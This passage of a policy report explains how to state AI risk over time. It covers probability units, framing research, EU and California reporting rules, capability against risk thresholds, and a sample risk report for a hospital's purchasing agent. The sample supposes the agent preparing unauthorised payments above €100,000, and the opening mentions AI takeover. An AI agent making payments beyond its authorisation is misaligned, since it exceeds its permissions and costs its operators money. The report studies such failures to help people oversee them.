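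Comparisons with other industries also need matching units of time. The AI Futures Project contrasts its figure of 1 in 100 per month with the US aviation regulator's limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour for a catastrophic failure. A month has about 730 hours, so 1% a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour. That is roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, whereas comparing the two figures without converting them gives ten million times. This ratio covers only probability, and an AI takeover would also be far worse than a plane crash.

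### Six ways to state one risk

These conversions work only if the monthly risk stays the same. Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance of a serious failure each month from January to June, and a 2% chance each month from July, when its operator will give it twice as much work. An assessor could report this in at least six ways.

| Form | Example | Decision it serves | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
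| Rate | "1% a month at present" | Whether to keep the agent running now | The increase in July |
| Probability by a date | "16.6% by 31 December" | Whether to approve or insure the whole year | When the danger comes |
| Curve over time | "1% a month until June, then 2%" | When to review the agent or add safeguards | How unsure the later part is, unless the curve has a range |
| Risk tier | "Tier 3: 10–30% a year" | Which agreed safeguards to apply | Changes within the tier |
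| Capability threshold | "Cannot break into a secure network unaided" | Which tests and safeguards the agent needs before release | How much people use it, and for what |
| Verbal term | "Moderate" | Whether to read further | The probability, the period and often the event |

The operator deciding on the extra work needs the curve. The work would raise the yearly probability by about five percentage points, from 11.4%. Neither the capability threshold nor the tier would show this increase, because the agent's abilities stay the same and both yearly figures fall in the same tier. Tiers can also exaggerate a small change, since a system that goes from 29% to 31% moves up a tier, while one that goes from 11% to 29% stays in the same tier.

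Tiers are useful because people can agree in advance what each one requires. Caputo and colleagues would define them, where possible, as an X% chance of a harm of size Y. In one of their illustrations, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. The illustration needs to include a time period, because a risk of 1% a year adds up to 4.9% over five years.

For a changing system, a probability by a fixed date together with a short curve is probably the best combination.

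### How people understand repeated risk

The period over which a risk is reported can affect how people judge it. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked why so many American drivers didn't wear seat belts. On a single trip, a person had about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of a fatal accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disabling injury. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, those chances rise to about 1% and 33%. People who considered the lifetime figures viewed seat belts more favourably than people who considered the risk of a single trip. The study measured this difference in stated attitudes, which are weaker evidence than behaviour.

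Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher found a similar effect for floods in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (2006). In one of three experiments, participants who were told the risk over a longer period, such as 30 years, perceived more danger than those who were told the risk for a single year. The two descriptions can be equivalent, since a 1% chance of a flood each year is about a 26% chance of at least one flood in 30 years. In another experiment, people who had looked at photographs of flooded houses perceived more risk than a control group, although the photographs contained no information about how often floods occur.

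It is fairer to report risk over both a short and a long period, and to explain why each matters for the decision, than to report only one. An assessor can choose 30 years to alarm people or a day to reassure them, and these results don't show that the longer period gives the correct impression.

Readers can misinterpret probabilities expressed in words. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 people to interpret sentences from climate reports as numerical probabilities. The panel uses "very likely" for a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" for one below 10%. Participants' answers were often outside the official ranges and closer to 50%, even when they had the official definitions in front of them. In a later study across 24 countries, Budescu and other colleagues (2014) found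 that readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the word.

Some assessors avoid giving a range because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), with 5,780 participants in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. A numerical range reduced trust only slightly, and by less than a verbal statement that the true figure might be higher or lower.

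Most of these participants were members of the public. Officials may differ, because they have advisers and can ask questions, and some of them work with probabilities every day. But even experts can mean different things by the same phrase. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the American intelligence official Sherman Kent describes a 1951 intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

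*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Participants who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more interested in gathering further information, than those who received verbal ones. But when participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence, especially among the less accurate participants.

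The evidence for giving numbers alongside words therefore applies to officials too. The evidence about stating risk over long or short periods is less certain to apply to them, because a regulator responsible for a whole industry may already think in years. The effects found with seat belts and floods may not be as large for a minister reading about AI.

### What the rules in Europe and California say about time

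The European Union's rules are the more detailed. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it accept several duties that concern time:

- For each risk with defined tiers, they estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must give their assumptions.
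- Before release, they explain why a model's risk is acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.
- They describe how they intend to develop the model further over the next six months.
- They update the report on each of their most capable models at least every six months.
- They reassess their whole safety framework at least every 12 months.

An update is due sooner if something materially undermines the case that the risk is acceptable. The code's examples include new abilities, access to additional tools, a change in how people use the model, and a serious incident or near miss. If the company itself changes the model, it must complete the new assessment before releasing the change. These rules are close to what a changing system needs, because they recognize that events, as well as the passage of time, can make an assessment out of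 date.

A company can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, or if the company will release a more capable model within a month. The first exception applies even if use of the model has grown. The code lists changed use as grounds for an earlier update, but the company has to judge whether the change is material.

The largest gap is in the estimate of harm. The code calls for its probability and severity but doesn't specify a period, and it allows a score such as "moderate" or a matrix entry such as "probability: unlikely". One company could estimate harm over the next six months and another over the model's whole life. A signatory must forecast when it will reach the next tier, but it doesn't have to give the probability of a catastrophe by any date.

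The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk systems (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, a briefing with updates to October 2026). The code of practice appears unchanged. In September 2026, the European Commission's official web page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, still presented the version of 10 July 2025. According to the page, the code is voluntary and its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that follow the code are not legally presumed to comply with the Act.

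The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that, at a meeting in July, the office discussed assessing systemic risk with information about how people use models in practice. This information could supply the exposure figures that incident reports usually lack.

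Companies' risk reports are still difficult to compare. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that the office enforces the rules using definitions that companies partly set for themselves. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies' evaluations of biological risk differ in their methods, baselines and reporting formats. A common assessment period would be a simple first step, though it would not solve all of these problems.

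California's SB 53 has a shorter reporting cycle. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Under the law as signed, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of advanced models. The default is every three months, but Mayer Brown (2025) notes that a developer can instead choose "another reasonable schedule" and communicate it in writing.

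These summaries can cover unreleased models, but the public won't see them, since *SB 53* lets developers submit them confidentially and exempts them from the state's public records law. Developers must also publish a report before they release a new or substantially modified model. They review their published safety framework once a year and publish any changes within 30 days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

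SB 53 sets how often developers must send summaries of their risk assessments, but not how far ahead those assessments must look. A quarterly summary could cover the past quarter, the next quarter or the next ten years. The law also defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident, so the definition would exclude harm that accumulates without such an incident.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

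Both sets of rules let developers rely heavily on capability thresholds. The EU code requires companies to define their tiers by what a model can do, and makes risk estimates optional. Companies' own policies are similar. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes capability in these policies as a proxy for risk, meaning that if a model reaches a certain level, the developer presumes it is too dangerous without further safeguards.

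The main advantage of a capability threshold is that evaluators can test whether a model has reached it. For example, they can check whether a model completes a simulated cyberattack even if they don't know how many criminals will try to use it. They can also run the test before release, when there is no record of use.

The results may still be hard to interpret. Pistillo cites OpenAI's 2023 framework, which refers to "meaningfully improved" assistance with weapons, a phrase that reasonable observers could read differently. Caputo and colleagues add that an evaluation only sets a lower limit on what a model can do, since a better prompt or new software around the model may reveal more. An old evaluation also doesn't cover ways around the model's safeguards that were found after it was run.

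A risk threshold, such as "at most a 1% chance of a major attack per year", sets a limit on the harm people care about. It takes account of safeguards, attackers and the number of users, and regulators can use it to add up the risk from several companies. But the range of estimated risk is often so wide that the threshold falls inside it. A company that wants to release its product will then be tempted to argue for the lower end.

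*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey on this question and shows how experts weighed the two kinds of threshold. In September and October 2024, 166 of 379 invited experts rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They came mainly from leading research institutions and an expert network of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

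| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| A company should examine a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Someone should check systems against the thresholds at regular intervals | 1.41 |
| Someone should check them whenever a new version appears | 1.30 |
| The lack of reliable risk estimates makes risk thresholds difficult to use | 1.23 |
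| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
| Capability thresholds should show when a system needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds difficult to use | 1.21 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | 0.54 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision, such as no deployment | 0.00 |

The experts thus wanted risk to influence the decision but gave no overall support to an automatic rule. They were about equally worried about the quality of measurements of risk and of capability, so the survey doesn't support the common view that only risk thresholds are hard to apply. Participants from outside the private sector mildly favoured basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (average 0.70), while those from the private sector were neutral (average −0.08).

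One reason for caution is that more than half of those invited didn't take part, and only about 116 people answered the later questions. An average of zero can mean that everyone is indifferent or that opposing views cancel out. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that a questionnaire about thresholds may have suggested that thresholds are desirable. The answers also date from late 2024, before much of the recent growth in the use of AI agents.

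Risk thresholds and capability thresholds can work together if the risk threshold is set first. Suppose a government accepts a 1% yearly chance of a certain kind of attack. Analysts estimate that, at a given capability level and with present safeguards, every 1,000 users add a hazard of 0.1% a year. A model at that level is acceptable for up to 10,000 users. If the number of users grows to 20,000, the risk rises to about 2%, although the model's score on a capability test would stay the same. The capability threshold should therefore come with a maximum number of users and a date for recalculating the link between capability and risk.

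*CFG's AI risk thresholds*, a proposal from the Centre for Future Generations before the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, suggests that governments begin with interim thresholds for computing power and dangerous abilities, then replace them with quantitative ones where possible. This order is sensible as long as interim thresholds don't become permanent merely because they are easy to measure. Until risk estimates improve, a capability threshold is the better trigger for further tests and safeguards, but a risk threshold is needed to judge whether those safeguards are enough.

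### A sample report

A hypothetical hospital group uses an AI agent to order supplies and prepare payments. Its managers want to know whether one employee is enough to check large payments or they need a second. An assessor could answer them on one page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The agent prepares an unauthorised payment of more than €100,000, and the money leaves the group's account |
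| Severity | €100,000 to €2 million per event, because the bank blocks larger payments |
| Assessment period | 1 January to 30 June 2027 |
| Exposure | 150,000 tasks, rising steadily from 20,000 in January to 30,000 in June |
| Assumed policy | The model and its permissions stay the same, and one employee checks every payment above €100,000 |
| Estimate | 8.6% chance of at least one event, with a range from 3% to 24% |
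| Estimate with the planned response | 4.8%, if a second employee also checks these payments from 1 April |
| Direction of change | Rising, from 1.2% in January to 1.8% in June, because the workload grows |
| Risk from April to June, if nothing has gone wrong by then | 4.9% with one check, 1.0% with two |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027 |
| Reasons to revise it sooner | A new model, tool or permission; a workload more than a fifth above the forecast; four or more attempted unauthorised payments above €100,000 in one month; or any actual loss |

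The main estimate multiplies two rates. In 400,000 live and simulated tasks, the agent attempted 12 unauthorised payments above €100,000, or three per 100,000 tasks. In drills, employees mistakenly approved 4 of 200 false payments, or 2%. The product is 0.6 events per million tasks. Over 150,000 tasks, the cumulative hazard is 0.09, which corresponds to an 8.6% probability of at least one event.

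The range reflects the small number of attempts and mistakes, which leaves the hazard uncertain by a factor of about three in either direction. It doesn't include the possibility that real unauthorised payments are more convincing than the ones in the drills, and the assessor should say so next to the figure. The estimate for two checks also depends on the assumption that the second employee catches four fifths of the payments the first one misses. If both employees tend to miss the same payments, the second check will reduce the risk by less.

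Suppose the managers have set a limit of 5% for the half-year. One check probably isn't enough to meet it, and adding a second in April would only just meet it. Adding the second check in January instead would reduce the estimate to 1.8%, which gives the managers a reason to act earlier than they had planned that a rating of "moderate risk" would not have given them.

The managers need an estimate up to June to decide about staff now, but the report expires before then because by April they should have three more months of evidence and can replace it. The expiry date also protects them against changes that the other triggers miss. If attempted unauthorised payments became five times as frequent from January, there would be an 81% chance of seeing four or more in one month by the end of March. If they only doubled, the chance would be 13%, so the managers would probably not notice until the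 next assessment.
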